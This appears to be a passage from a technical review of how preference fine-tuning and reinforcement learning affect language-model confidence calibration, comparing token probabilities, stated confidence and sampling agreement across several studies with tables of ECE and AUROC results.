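*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their chat versions on 22,267 factual questions. It measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. The last two columns of the table show how many answers with confidence of at least 0.95 were wrong.

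| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, chat | ECE, base | ECE, chat | Wrong at 0.95 or above, base | Wrong at 0.95 or above, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 52.3% | 41.6% | 0.097 | 0.378 | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.9% | 37.9% | 0.042 | 0.400 | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3% | 45.6% | 0.018 | 0.262 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 57.7% | 47.6% | 0.017 | 0.264 | 3.2% | 10.5% |
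| Qwen3 14B | 51.0% | 43.4% | 0.066 | 0.371 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

Lower accuracy accounts for part of the increase in ECE. The Llama chat model was almost 10 points less accurate than the base model. If it was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence was about 0.72, compared with about 0.55 for the base model. The chat models also gave many more correct answers with high confidence. At a confidence of at least 0.95, the Llama base model gave 1,406 right answers and 38 wrong ones, while the chat model gave 4,996 right and 596 wrong.

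The chat format also contributes to the problem. In a separate test, Mistral's base model made 63 confident errors. Its chat model made 1,630 with the usual chat format and 864 with the same plain prompt as the base model. Huang and colleagues conclude that the changed weights explain most of the increase, but with the plain prompt, the chat model showed only about half of the increase for Mistral, a third for Qwen3 8B and 15% for Llama 3 8B, and the rest appeared only with the chat format.

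They also sampled ten more answers to each question that had received a confident but wrong answer, and 68.4% of these errors came back unchanged. They report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 in chat models. This drop can't be a general result of preference fine-tuning, because semantic entropy did much better in the tests by Farquhar and colleagues, which mostly used chat models.

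Some chat models are much better calibrated than others. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) report in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* that Meta's own release of Llama 3.1 8B had decent calibration on multiple-choice questions. They excluded that model and chose four with notably poor calibration, including Ai2's version of Llama 3.1 8B. Their figures therefore show how bad miscalibration can get but provide little evidence of how common it is.

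### How a reward sharpens probabilities

RLHF usually maximizes a reward $r$ minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over responses sampled from the new model $\pi$. It is zero if the two models are identical and positive otherwise. A larger $\beta$ keeps the new model closer to the old one. To find the best $\pi$, define

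$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for $r$ and substituting it into the objective gives

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$. The optimum is therefore the starting distribution multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$. The starting model has usually been through supervised fine-tuning, but the examples below treat it as a calibrated base model.

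Suppose the judges tend to like typical answers, so that the reward rises with the starting model's own log-probability: $r = a \log \pi_0(y \mid x)$, plus a constant. Then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)^{1 + a/\beta}.$$

The training has raised every probability to a power and normalized the results. If $a = 1.5\beta$, the power is 2.5. For a question with two possible answers at 0.7 and 0.3, the calculation is

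$$\frac{0.7^{2.5}}{0.7^{2.5} + 0.3^{2.5}} = \frac{0.410}{0.410 + 0.049} \approx 0.89.$$

The model now has a confidence of 0.89 in an answer that is right 70% of the time. Dividing the logits by 2.5 raises each probability to the power $1/2.5$, which brings back 0.7 and 0.3. The same temperature works for every question, as in the experiment by Kadavath and colleagues. Lowering a base model's temperature sharpens the probabilities in the same way, so it makes sense that an RLHF model would resemble a base model at a lower temperature. The match is exact only for one-token answers such as option letters, because in a longer answer, sharpening the probability of the whole string differs from sharpening each token separately.

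### Rewards that favor particular answers

Now suppose the judges prefer answers that name a famous person, regardless of the starting model's probabilities, and that training on this preference multiplies the odds of a famous name by four. The table shows two questions, each with one famous and one obscure candidate.

| Question | Famous name before | Famous name after | After dividing the logits by 2.64 |
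|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.55 |

A temperature of 2.64 corrects the model's confidence on the first question. On the second, the reward has changed which answer the model gives the higher probability, and the model now has a confidence of 0.63 in an answer that is right 30% of the time. No temperature can lower that confidence below 0.5. A correction would have to identify the questions on which the reward favored the wrong answer.

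Real rewards probably both sharpen the distribution and favor particular answers. If they mostly sharpen, rescaling with a single temperature should remove most of the calibration error. If they mostly favor particular answers, a large error should remain after rescaling, and the signal should also become worse at ranking answers.

### Why DPO can overshoot

DPO skips the separate reward model. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, it minimizes

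$$-\log \sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)},$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The slope of this loss with respect to $\Delta$ is $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. As Huang and colleagues point out, that is negative for every finite $\Delta$, so widening the gap between the two responses always lowers the loss.

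Disagreement among judges can limit how far training increases $\Delta$. If 70% of them prefer $y_w$ and the data contain both verdicts in that proportion, the average loss is smallest when $\sigma(\beta\Delta) = 0.7$. At $\beta = 0.05$, the value Xie and colleagues used in their DPO experiment, reaching this limit means multiplying the odds of the preferred response by $(7/3)^{20}$, or about 23 million. Training normally stops long before that. If each pair appears with only one verdict, there is no limit.

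Xiao and colleagues call the result preference collapse: the model favors the preferred response more strongly than people do. They argue that the effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is correct. This is plausible, but it assumes that a tendency learned from whole responses extends to single letters.

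The choice of preference pairs also matters. Xie and colleagues found that AUROC dropped after DPO, but they used an empty string as the rejected response to GSM8K and TriviaQA questions. Training on human preferences may not have the same effect.

### Reward models that prefer confident wording

Stated confidence can rise for a different reason. In RLHF, a reward model scores each response, and it may give higher scores to responses that sound sure. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this on about 3,000 pairs from RewardBench, where each prompt has a better and a worse response. They added an instruction to rate confidence from 0 to 10, then attached a random high rating (7 to 10) or low rating (0 to 3) to each response.

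| Comparison | ArmoRM | Tülu 2 DPO | Llama 3 reward model | Llama 3 reward model after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the better response, no ratings | 92% | 75% | 83% | 82% |
| Prefers the better response when it has a low rating and the worse one a high rating | 41% | 64% | 48% | 69% |
| Prefers the high rating on two copies of the better response | 97% | 60% | 97% | 64% |
| Prefers the high rating on two copies of the worse response | 87% | 59% | 94% | 38% |

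ArmoRM and the Llama model are reward models for reinforcement learning. Tülu 2 DPO is a chat model, but any DPO model implies a reward of $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_0)$ for each response. Before correction, all three favored responses with high confidence ratings, largely regardless of quality. The ratings reversed most of ArmoRM's choices. A high rating on the worse response in a pair is not always a mistake, however, because that response may be correct but less suitable in length or tone.

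Leng and colleagues then looked at models trained with such rewards. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, two models gave a wide range of confidence ratings after supervised fine-tuning, but mostly gave ratings near the top of the scale after preference fine-tuning.

The effect on calibration is less clear. Leng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with PPO, a standard RLHF algorithm, and tested them on six sets of questions with and without reasoning. They write that PPO made calibration worse, but ECE rose in only 11 of the 24 comparisons and fell in 13. Accuracy often improved, which lowers the ECE of an overconfident model. If the models were overconfident throughout, adding ECE to accuracy gives an estimate of their mean stated confidence. By this estimate, PPO raised stated confidence in all 24 comparisons, but only by about one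 percentage point on average. The estimated means were already at least 0.86 before PPO.

Leng and colleagues found stronger evidence that the reward model matters when they kept the biased reward model but added the request for a rating to a quarter of the single-turn training prompts. When Llama answered without reasoning, its estimated mean confidence rose to between 0.99 and 1.00 on all six sets, and its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.52. The effect on Mistral was smaller. Ordinary preference data rarely include requests for a numerical rating, which may be why standard PPO changed stated confidence so little.

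### Correcting the reward

The first remedy that Leng and colleagues propose is to train the reward model further, so that it prefers high ratings on better responses and low ratings on worse ones. The last column of the table above shows the result. The second remedy keeps the reward model and changes how PPO uses it. It removes the rating from the response, computes the reward $\hat r$ for the remaining text, and then adjusts it:

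$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\bar r$ is a running average of past rewards and $s$ is the model's confidence rating on a scale of 0 to 1. If a response scores one point above average, a rating of 1 adds a point and a rating of 0 subtracts one. If it scores one point below average, the effects reverse. The adjustment is linear in $s$, so the rating that earns the most reward is always 0 or 1, even if the model should be 70% sure. The method also treats an above-average reward as a sign that the answer is correct.

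On CommonsenseQA without reasoning, Llama's ECE was 0.173 after standard PPO, 0.121 with the corrected reward model and 0.046 with the adjusted reward. AUROC, in the same order, was 0.58, 0.56 and 0.58. Both methods lowered the ratings on this set without making them better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Scores on two tests of general chat ability stayed close to those for standard PPO.

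A version for DPO improved discrimination more. Leng and colleagues trained a Mistral model that had already been through DPO on pairs with ratings. AUROC improved in all 12 comparisons with the original DPO model. On GSM8K with reasoning, it rose from 0.525 to 0.718, and ECE fell from 0.418 to 0.189. Some of the gain came from the extra data, since ordinary DPO on the same responses without ratings gave an AUROC of 0.595 and an ECE of 0.346.

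### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Models rewarded only for correctness are still overconfident, even though this reward doesn't involve a human preference for confident wording. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 500 examples from each of two tasks, CommonsenseQA and classifying prompts as safe or unsafe. They measured confidence as the probability of the final answer's token. The table gives results for the smallest model, and the last row shows a version of GRPO that they modified to reduce overconfidence.

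| Version of Qwen3 1.7B | CommonsenseQA accuracy | CommonsenseQA ECE | Moderation accuracy | Moderation ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.5% | 29.9% | 82.2% | 16.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68.6% | 7.4% | 83.7% | 3.5% |
| GRPO | 73.7% | 24.4% | 87.8% | 12.2% |
| GRPO with calibration loss | 73.7% | 16.0% | 88.6% | 8.7% |

ECE was close to the error rate both before and after GRPO, so confidence was near 1 on almost every answer. GRPO did not cause this overconfidence, and it lowered ECE only by making the model more accurate. To see why it didn't help more, Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each question from the models before GRPO. In 94.6% to 99.9% of these responses, the final answer had a probability above 0.99. Reinforcement learning strengthens responses the model already samples, so GRPO had almost no moderately confident responses to reinforce.

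They then replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that had led to a different answer. The model switched to the new answer in 92% to 100% of cases, usually still with a probability close to 1. As in the experiments by Fu and colleagues and by Welch and colleagues, the final token mostly repeats a conclusion already present in the reasoning. The supervised fine-tuned version answered without reasoning, so its lower ECE may come from the missing reasoning as much as from the training method.

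Confidence measured elsewhere in a response can behave differently. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compares three models' confidence before, during and after reasoning. The model trained with reinforcement learning was poorly calibrated before it reasoned, but its confidence in completed responses was the most useful of the three. Discarding its low-confidence responses improved the combined answer. After supervised fine-tuning, confidence overlapped more between good and bad responses. The third model was trained with on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's predictions on the student's outputs. Its confidence after reasoning was inversely related to correctness, so discarding low-confidence responses made results worse.

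### Repairing token confidence with labelled questions

Some repairs change only the prompt or the way the model generates answers. Huang and colleagues tried five, including instructing the model to be cautious, asking it to correct itself in a second turn, and using agreement among ten samples. None removed more than 8.3% of the confident errors made by the chat version of Llama 3 8B. The cautious instructions also removed more than a third of its correct answers.

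Xiao and colleagues instead fine-tuned chat models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, using the ordinary loss $-\log p$ on the correct letter. They call this calibration-aware fine-tuning, although the basic version is just supervised fine-tuning on the answers. The table compares the method's ECE with that of temperature scaling on new questions from the same sources and on ARC-Challenge, which was not in the training data.

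| Model | Same sources: before | Temperature | Fine-tuning | ARC: before | Temperature | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Ai2) | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

Fine-tuning to repair the option probabilities gave a lower ECE than temperature scaling for every model on familiar questions. On ARC, it was clearly better for OLMo and Mistral, slightly worse for Vicuna, and about equal for Llama. Accuracy rose by one to four points on the familiar questions. The models also did about as well as before in comparisons of chat quality, so the repair kept the gains from preference fine-tuning.

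A second version also trains the model to predict the question text and adds a penalty for calibration error. It raised Llama's accuracy on the familiar sources from 62% to 83%, with an ECE of 0.090. On ARC, accuracy reached only 80%, the same as with the simpler version, so most of the gain did not carry over to new sources.

### Using the base model as a reference

Labelled questions can be expensive, especially in fields such as medicine. Luo and colleagues replace the labels with the base model's probabilities. The base and chat models answer the same unlabelled questions, and the method fits a temperature that makes the chat model's distribution over the options match the base model's.

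It uses only the questions on which the two models choose the same option. Suppose a question has two options, the base model gives A a probability of 0.7, and the chat model chooses B. No temperature can make the chat model favor A, so the fitting procedure keeps raising the temperature to approach an even split, the closest it can get to the base model's probabilities. Enough questions like this would make the chat model underconfident. The base model's confidence in A is also a poor guide to whether B is correct, particularly if fine-tuning has improved the model.

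The table gives average ECE over the 57 subjects of MMLU.

| Chat model | Before | Base model as reference | Temperature from labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 16.4% | 8.4% | 8.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.7% | 8.6% | 9.7% |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 16.2% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 12.9% | 7.8% | 8.4% |

The method did about as well as temperature scaling fitted on a small labelled set for each subject. The base model doesn't have to be the one the chat model was fine-tuned from. With Gemma 3 12B's base model as the reference, GPT-4o's ECE on MedMCQA fell from 21.2% to 7.0%. Base models from two other families reduced it to 7.8% and 8.0%.

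The method also works for P(True), which can be badly overconfident in chat models. For the chat version of Qwen2.5 32B on TruthfulQA, ECE fell from 31.0% to 5.2%. A later method, *DiCal* (2026), also uses disagreement to calibrate a fine-tuned model without changing its weights.

On MedMCQA, DPO raised the uncorrected ECE of Ai2's model by about ten points, but adjusting with a single temperature brought ECE down to 4.6%, 5.4% and 6.0% for the model's three stages. Most of the increase therefore looks like overall sharpening of the probabilities. ECE can't rule out distortions that vary from question to question, though, because errors on individual questions may cancel within a bin.

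### Changing the training itself

Huang and colleagues propose capping the DPO gap. They replace $\beta\Delta$ in the loss with the smaller of $\beta\Delta$ and a limit, so a pair has no further effect once its $\beta\Delta$ reaches the limit. The limit is at most 3.8 and is lower when the starting model is uncertain.

The cap was tested on Mistral 7B's chat model over ten passes through the preference data. With standard DPO, confident errors rose from 1,630 after the first pass to 2,409 after the eighth, and accuracy fell from 47.6% after the first pass to 42.9% after the tenth. With the cap, accuracy stayed at 47.6%, and there were 1,480 confident errors after the tenth pass. Expected calibration error (ECE) still rose from 0.279 to 0.363, compared with 0.410 for standard DPO. The cap prevented only 39 confident errors after a single pass, so it matters mainly in long training runs. With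 Qwen3 8B, standard DPO did not widen the gap much, and the cap made little difference.

For reinforcement learning on checkable answers, Yaldiz and colleagues use GRPO to train the reasoning and a separate loss to train the final answer's token. This loss moves the token towards a probability of 1 if the answer is right, and towards an even split between the options if it is wrong. Across three model sizes and four test sets, this lowered ECE by up to 8.4 points compared with standard GRPO. Accuracy was usually similar, though it fell by 2.7 points for Qwen3 4B on CommonsenseQA.

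The targets leave some overconfidence even if training works perfectly. Suppose a model can't tell the answers in some group apart, a fraction $p$ of them are right, and each question has $K$ options. The loss is then smallest when the probability of the chosen answer is

$$p + \frac{1-p}{K},$$

which is higher than $p$. For a choice between safe and unsafe with $p = 0.7$, the result is 0.85. On the moderation set, where the three models were right 88% to 90% of the time, this excess would average between five and six points. Their measured ECE was 7.1% to 8.7%, so the choice of targets may explain most of the remaining error. Yaldiz and colleagues found that rescaling the confidences after this training usually gave the best calibration overall.

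## Direct comparisons of stated and token confidence

By 2023 there was evidence that preference fine-tuning distorts token probabilities, and the most widely used chat models generally did not return them. Tian and colleagues therefore tested whether chat models could state better probabilities than their output distributions imply. Their results led to the common view that a chat model's stated confidence is better calibrated than its token probabilities, although the study did not measure token probabilities in the usual sense.

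### The study behind the common view

The study tested gpt-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B Chat. It used 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 from SciQ (science exam questions written by crowdworkers) and all 817 from TruthfulQA. GPT-4 or gpt-3.5-turbo judged whether each answer matched the reference answer.

Tian and colleagues' tables use the model's "conditional probability" of its answer as the baseline. To estimate it, they drew ten answers, grouped those with the same meaning and took the largest group's share. The baseline is therefore a sampling frequency, not a token confidence, even for Llama 2, whose public weights make token probabilities directly available.

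The table gives results for gpt-3.5-turbo. When the model gives four guesses, the confidence is the probability stated for the most likely one. The last three columns show selective accuracy, which is the accuracy of the answers left after discarding the least confident ones, averaged over all cut-offs.

| Signal | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, SciQ | ECE, TruthfulQA | Selective accuracy, TriviaQA | Selective accuracy, SciQ | Selective accuracy, TruthfulQA |
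|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling frequency | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 | 0.869 | 0.752 | 0.418 |
| P(True), estimated by sampling | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 | 0.826 | 0.677 | 0.384 |
| One guess with a probability | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 | 0.879 | 0.744 | 0.545 |
| Four guesses with probabilities | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 | 0.896 | 0.763 | 0.455 |
| One guess, probability in a second turn | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 | 0.855 | 0.677 | 0.483 |
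| Phrase, values from a survey | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 | 0.884 | 0.703 | 0.503 |
| Phrase, values fitted to labelled answers | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.125 | 0.878 | 0.674 | 0.492 |

Asking for four guesses cut expected calibration error (ECE) by more than half on all three datasets. The idea came from the finding in psychology that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. Across five models and three datasets, asking for four guesses gave a lower ECE than sampling frequency in 14 of 15 comparisons, and asking for one guess did so in 12.

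The advantage did not extend to selective accuracy, where stated confidence beat sampling frequency in only eight of the 15 comparisons, whether the model gave one guess or four. Claude 1 scored lower with stated confidence on every dataset. On SciQ with one guess, it scored 0.663 with stated confidence and 0.786 with sampling frequency. Stated confidence lowered Llama 2's scores on TriviaQA and SciQ but raised them on TruthfulQA.

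The tables label selective accuracy "AUC", but it is different from AUROC. When confidence carries no information, selective accuracy equals the model's ordinary accuracy, so it rises when the answers improve. This favored the baseline, which scored the most common of ten answers, since that answer is often more accurate than a single one. Some of Claude 1's loss to the baseline may therefore reflect less accurate answers rather than worse ranking.

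Temperature scaling widened the calibration gap between stated confidence and sampling frequency. On SciQ, the confidence gpt-3.5-turbo stated for a single guess initially had an expected calibration error (ECE) only slightly below that of sampling frequency. After scaling, the ECE of stated confidence fell to 0.084, while that of sampling frequency was 0.180. The gap probably widened because sampling frequency is exactly 1 when all ten samples agree, and temperature scaling can't change a confidence of 1.

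Tian and colleagues' sampling may also have hurt the baseline for the two Claude models. They kept the default top-p of 0.7, which limits each choice to the most likely tokens that together hold about 70% of the probability. Samples then agree more often than they would if drawn from the model's full distribution. For gpt-3.5-turbo, which had no such limit, 20 samples gave about the same calibration as 10.

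Tian and colleagues tested P(True) only on gpt-3.5-turbo, again by sampling the model's true-or-false verdicts. P(True) did worse than both the answer's frequency across samples and the confidence stated with a single guess on every measure they reported, including the two computed after temperature scaling. But sampled verdicts can hide differences in probability, so this is weak evidence about P(True) computed from logprobs.

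### When the model can only say "certain" or "uncertain"

Later studies reached different conclusions. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) reports both that stated confidence is better calibrated than raw token probabilities and that token-based methods are generally better calibrated than stated confidence, citing different work for each claim.

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, favored token probabilities. They tested Llama 2 7B Chat, Mistral 7B and two versions of GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions, which contains factual questions that people typed into Google. Each model gave a short answer followed by "certain" or "uncertain". Token confidence was the average logprob of the answer's tokens. Ni and colleagues sorted these averages into the same two categories, using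 the threshold that worked best on 20% of the questions, and tested it on the rest.

Their main measure, alignment, is the share of answers that were either certain and right or uncertain and wrong. The second column of the table gives the alignment a model would get by calling every answer uncertain, which equals its error rate.

| Model | Always "uncertain" | Stated confidence | Token confidence |
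|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 70.4% | 45.1% | 72.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.2% | 62.6% | 71.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 59.8% | 51.8% | 65.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 57.7% | 52.5% | 67.4% |

Token confidence outperformed stated confidence for all four models, but it beat always giving the same answer by only two points for the smaller models and six to ten for the larger ones. Much of its lead came from an adjusted threshold, which classed about 90% of Mistral's answers as uncertain. Stated confidence had no such adjustment. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that setting the threshold requires labelled questions from the same source, because the best threshold differed considerably between datasets.

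Correlations with correctness, which need no threshold, were also generally stronger for token confidence. The two signals were only weakly correlated with each other, with a rank correlation of 0.22 to 0.37 on Natural Questions, depending on the model.

A second experiment compared common and rare facts by asking the two GPT-3.5 models to name a celebrity's parent, a fact that often appears in the training text, or to name a child of that parent, which is harder. GPT-3.5 Turbo's token confidence had an alignment of 76.7% on the first kind of question and 88.2% on the second. Ni and colleagues conclude that models judge their knowledge better on less familiar questions. But the model got only 13.2% of the harder questions right, so always answering "uncertain" would have scored 86.8%. On the easier ones, the best constant answer would have scored 57.8%. Token confidence therefore added 19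 points on the familiar questions and about one on the unfamiliar ones, which suggests that the model judges its knowledge better on familiar questions.

### Numbers, hedges and token probabilities in 80 models

The broadest comparison comes from Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*. They tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question. A single prompt asked for a short explanation, an option letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, and told the model to hedge its wording if it was unsure. Three scores came from the same response:

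- the stated number
- the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities
- a hedging score, which another model, Llama 4 Maverick, assigned after reading the response with the number removed

The table shows a selection of models. Claude's service did not supply token probabilities.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, number | ECE, tokens | ECE, hedging | AUROC, number | AUROC, tokens | AUROC, hedging |
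|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.1% | 0.176 | 0.074 | 0.166 | 0.748 | 0.684 | 0.748 |
| GPT-4o | 72.6% | 0.208 | 0.125 | 0.194 | 0.706 | 0.646 | 0.728 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.5% | 0.177 | 0.091 | 0.162 | 0.721 | 0.707 | 0.744 |
| Grok 3 | 77.4% | 0.081 | 0.164 | 0.097 | 0.790 | 0.703 | 0.774 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.2% | 0.119 | – | 0.118 | 0.755 | – | 0.747 |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.7% | 0.228 | 0.149 | 0.218 | 0.689 | 0.688 | 0.705 |
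| Qwen3 0.6B | 24.8% | 0.663 | 0.579 | 0.356 | 0.526 | 0.570 | 0.763 |

Among the 13 closed models with token probabilities, the token score had a lower ECE than the stated number for ten, but the stated number had a higher AUROC for 11. In Tian and colleagues' results, stated confidence had been clearly better calibrated and about equal on the ranking measure. One reason for the difference may be that the token score here is averaged over a whole explanation. Many words in an explanation could have been phrased differently, and these lower the average even when the answer is certain. This can bring an overconfident model's score closer to its accuracy without helping to identify its errors.

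Tao and colleagues conclude that hedging is the best of the three signals, about 10% better on average than the next best in both ECE and AUROC. Much of this lead comes from weak models. Qwen3 0.6B had a higher AUROC for hedging (0.763) than GPT-4.1, although it got only a quarter of the questions right. Tao and colleagues found that small models often ignored the instructions, and that the judge rated these poor responses low in confidence. The judge also saw the question and the explanation. A judge that can answer most of the questions itself may notice mistakes, even though it was instructed to rate only how certain the response sounds.

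*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) lists three ways to turn hedges into numbers: fixed values chosen by people, values fitted to labelled examples, and values estimated by a judge model. Tao and colleagues tested their judge on invented sentences in which a named person believes something is "likely" or "doubtful", and its estimates rose with the confidence the phrase expressed. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) finds that models generally rank such phrases as people do but assign them distorted probabilities. A judge could therefore rank responses well but still give them badly calibrated scores.

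The study also covers six sizes of Qwen3 before and after post-training, which includes preference fine-tuning. Tao and colleagues write that post-training improved all three signals, but their figures show that it raised the ECE of token confidence at every size, for example from 0.310 to 0.363 for the 8B model. The ECE of the stated number fell at every size, from 0.359 to 0.320 for the same model. This difference helps explain why comparisons that use only chat models tend to favor stated confidence on calibration.

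For seven sizes of Qwen3, Tao and colleagues also sampled ten more responses and measured how many agreed with the original answer. This agreement rate had better ECE and AUROC than the stated confidence at every size. For Qwen3 32B, its ECE was 0.082 and its AUROC was 0.817. The prompt may explain the difference from the 2023 results. Tian and colleagues asked for only a guess, while Tao and colleagues had the model write an explanation first, which gives samples more chance to diverge.

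The main comparison leaves out responses that did not follow the required format, which made up 17% of all responses on average and far more for the smallest models. The figures for those models therefore cover only the questions they answered in a usable format.

### Long scientific answers

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) found in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* that neither stated nor token confidence worked on long answers. Their main experiment used 12 open models of up to 120 billion parameters and eight sets of science and math questions. The models wrote 685,000 responses, with average lengths from 286 tokens on simple word problems to 2,403 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The researchers tested all the signals on the same stored responses, so differences in the answers could not affect the comparison.

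The ordinary chat models stated only a few confidence values, mostly high ones, that were unrelated to accuracy. Stated confidence was somewhat better in the reasoning models, especially OpenAI's open gpt-oss models on the hardest questions. P(True) was close to 1 for many models whether or not the answer was right.

The token score, claim-conditioned probability, is designed to avoid penalizing alternative wordings. At each position, it compares the most likely tokens, uses a language classifier to decide which would change the meaning, and computes a confidence that ignores variation in wording alone. It then multiplies these confidences across the response. Even if every token in a 1,000-token response has a confidence of 0.99, the product is about 0.00004. Scores near zero were therefore almost inevitable, and one classifier mistake could dominate the result.

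This failure comes from multiplying probabilities over long texts, and the token probabilities themselves are not necessarily at fault. Müller and colleagues left out perplexity because it is not a number between 0 and 1, but its reciprocal, the geometric mean of the token probabilities, is. In Ma and colleagues' tests on math problems, averages over the whole response were among the better-calibrated scores, at least where accuracy was high.

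Only agreement among ten responses was well calibrated. For multiple-choice questions, the models judged each option separately as correct or incorrect, and the score was the share of the other responses that reached the same verdict. Agreeing on a verdict is easier than agreeing on an open answer, but the method also worked on arithmetic questions, where the responses had to reach the same number. Like semantic entropy, agreement doesn't detect mistakes that a model repeats in every response.

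A separate experiment measured the probabilities that up to 20 models assigned to the option letters. Preference-tuned models, except Mistral's, often put nearly all the probability on one letter. Reasoning models differed by developer. The gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral settled on an option early and gave it almost all the probability. Qwen3 and the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 compared several options in their reasoning, and their letter probabilities stayed more spread out and better calibrated. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain this but could not test it.

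### Whether reasoning improves stated confidence

Tian and colleagues found that reasoning before the answer did not improve gpt-3.5-turbo's stated confidence, but their prompt asked for a one-sentence explanation. Models trained to reason write hundreds or thousands of tokens, in which they compare alternatives and sometimes revise their answers.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary chat models built from the same or closely related 32-billion-parameter networks. Every model reasoned about the question, then about its confidence, and then chose one of ten phrases, each with a numerical range attached. The reasoning models were better on all of ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons. The table shows three pairs on two sets of factual questions, with the reasoning model second in each pair.

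| Model | TriviaQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | NonambigQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 71.8% | 0.129 | 0.769 | 51.7% | 0.297 | 0.720 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 | 49.1% | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| GLM-4 32B | 81.4% | 0.084 | 0.675 | 64.0% | 0.246 | 0.643 |
| GLM-Z1 32B | 82.4% | 0.029 | 0.777 | 57.0% | 0.209 | 0.721 |
| EXAONE 3.5 32B | 71.5% | 0.130 | 0.749 | 51.1% | 0.302 | 0.721 |
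| EXAONE Deep 32B | 68.7% | 0.104 | 0.763 | 45.2% | 0.288 | 0.743 |

These factual sets are the strongest evidence in the study. Reasoning barely raised accuracy on them and often lowered it, so the lower ECE must come from the confidence ratings themselves. The count of 33 may be unreliable, because the published results for two of the six reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, are identical in every column, which suggests a copying error.

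Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 edit R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning to find out which part of it mattered. R1-Distill-Qwen then read the edited version and gave a new answer and confidence rating.

| Reasoning on TriviaQA | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the part about confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
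| No reasoning | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing alternatives and backtracking hurt calibration the most. The edited text contained only steps that supported the final answer, which probably explains why the model became overconfident after reading it. Removing the hedges also raised confidence, but it improved AUROC because the model then gave either 95% or 65% almost every time, and the 95% answers were mostly right.

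Ordinary chat models also improved when their prompt included three examples of this kind of reasoning. For GLM-4 on TriviaQA, ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796, while accuracy rose by less than two points. Making a reasoning model reason for longer did not reliably help.

### Harder questions and refusals

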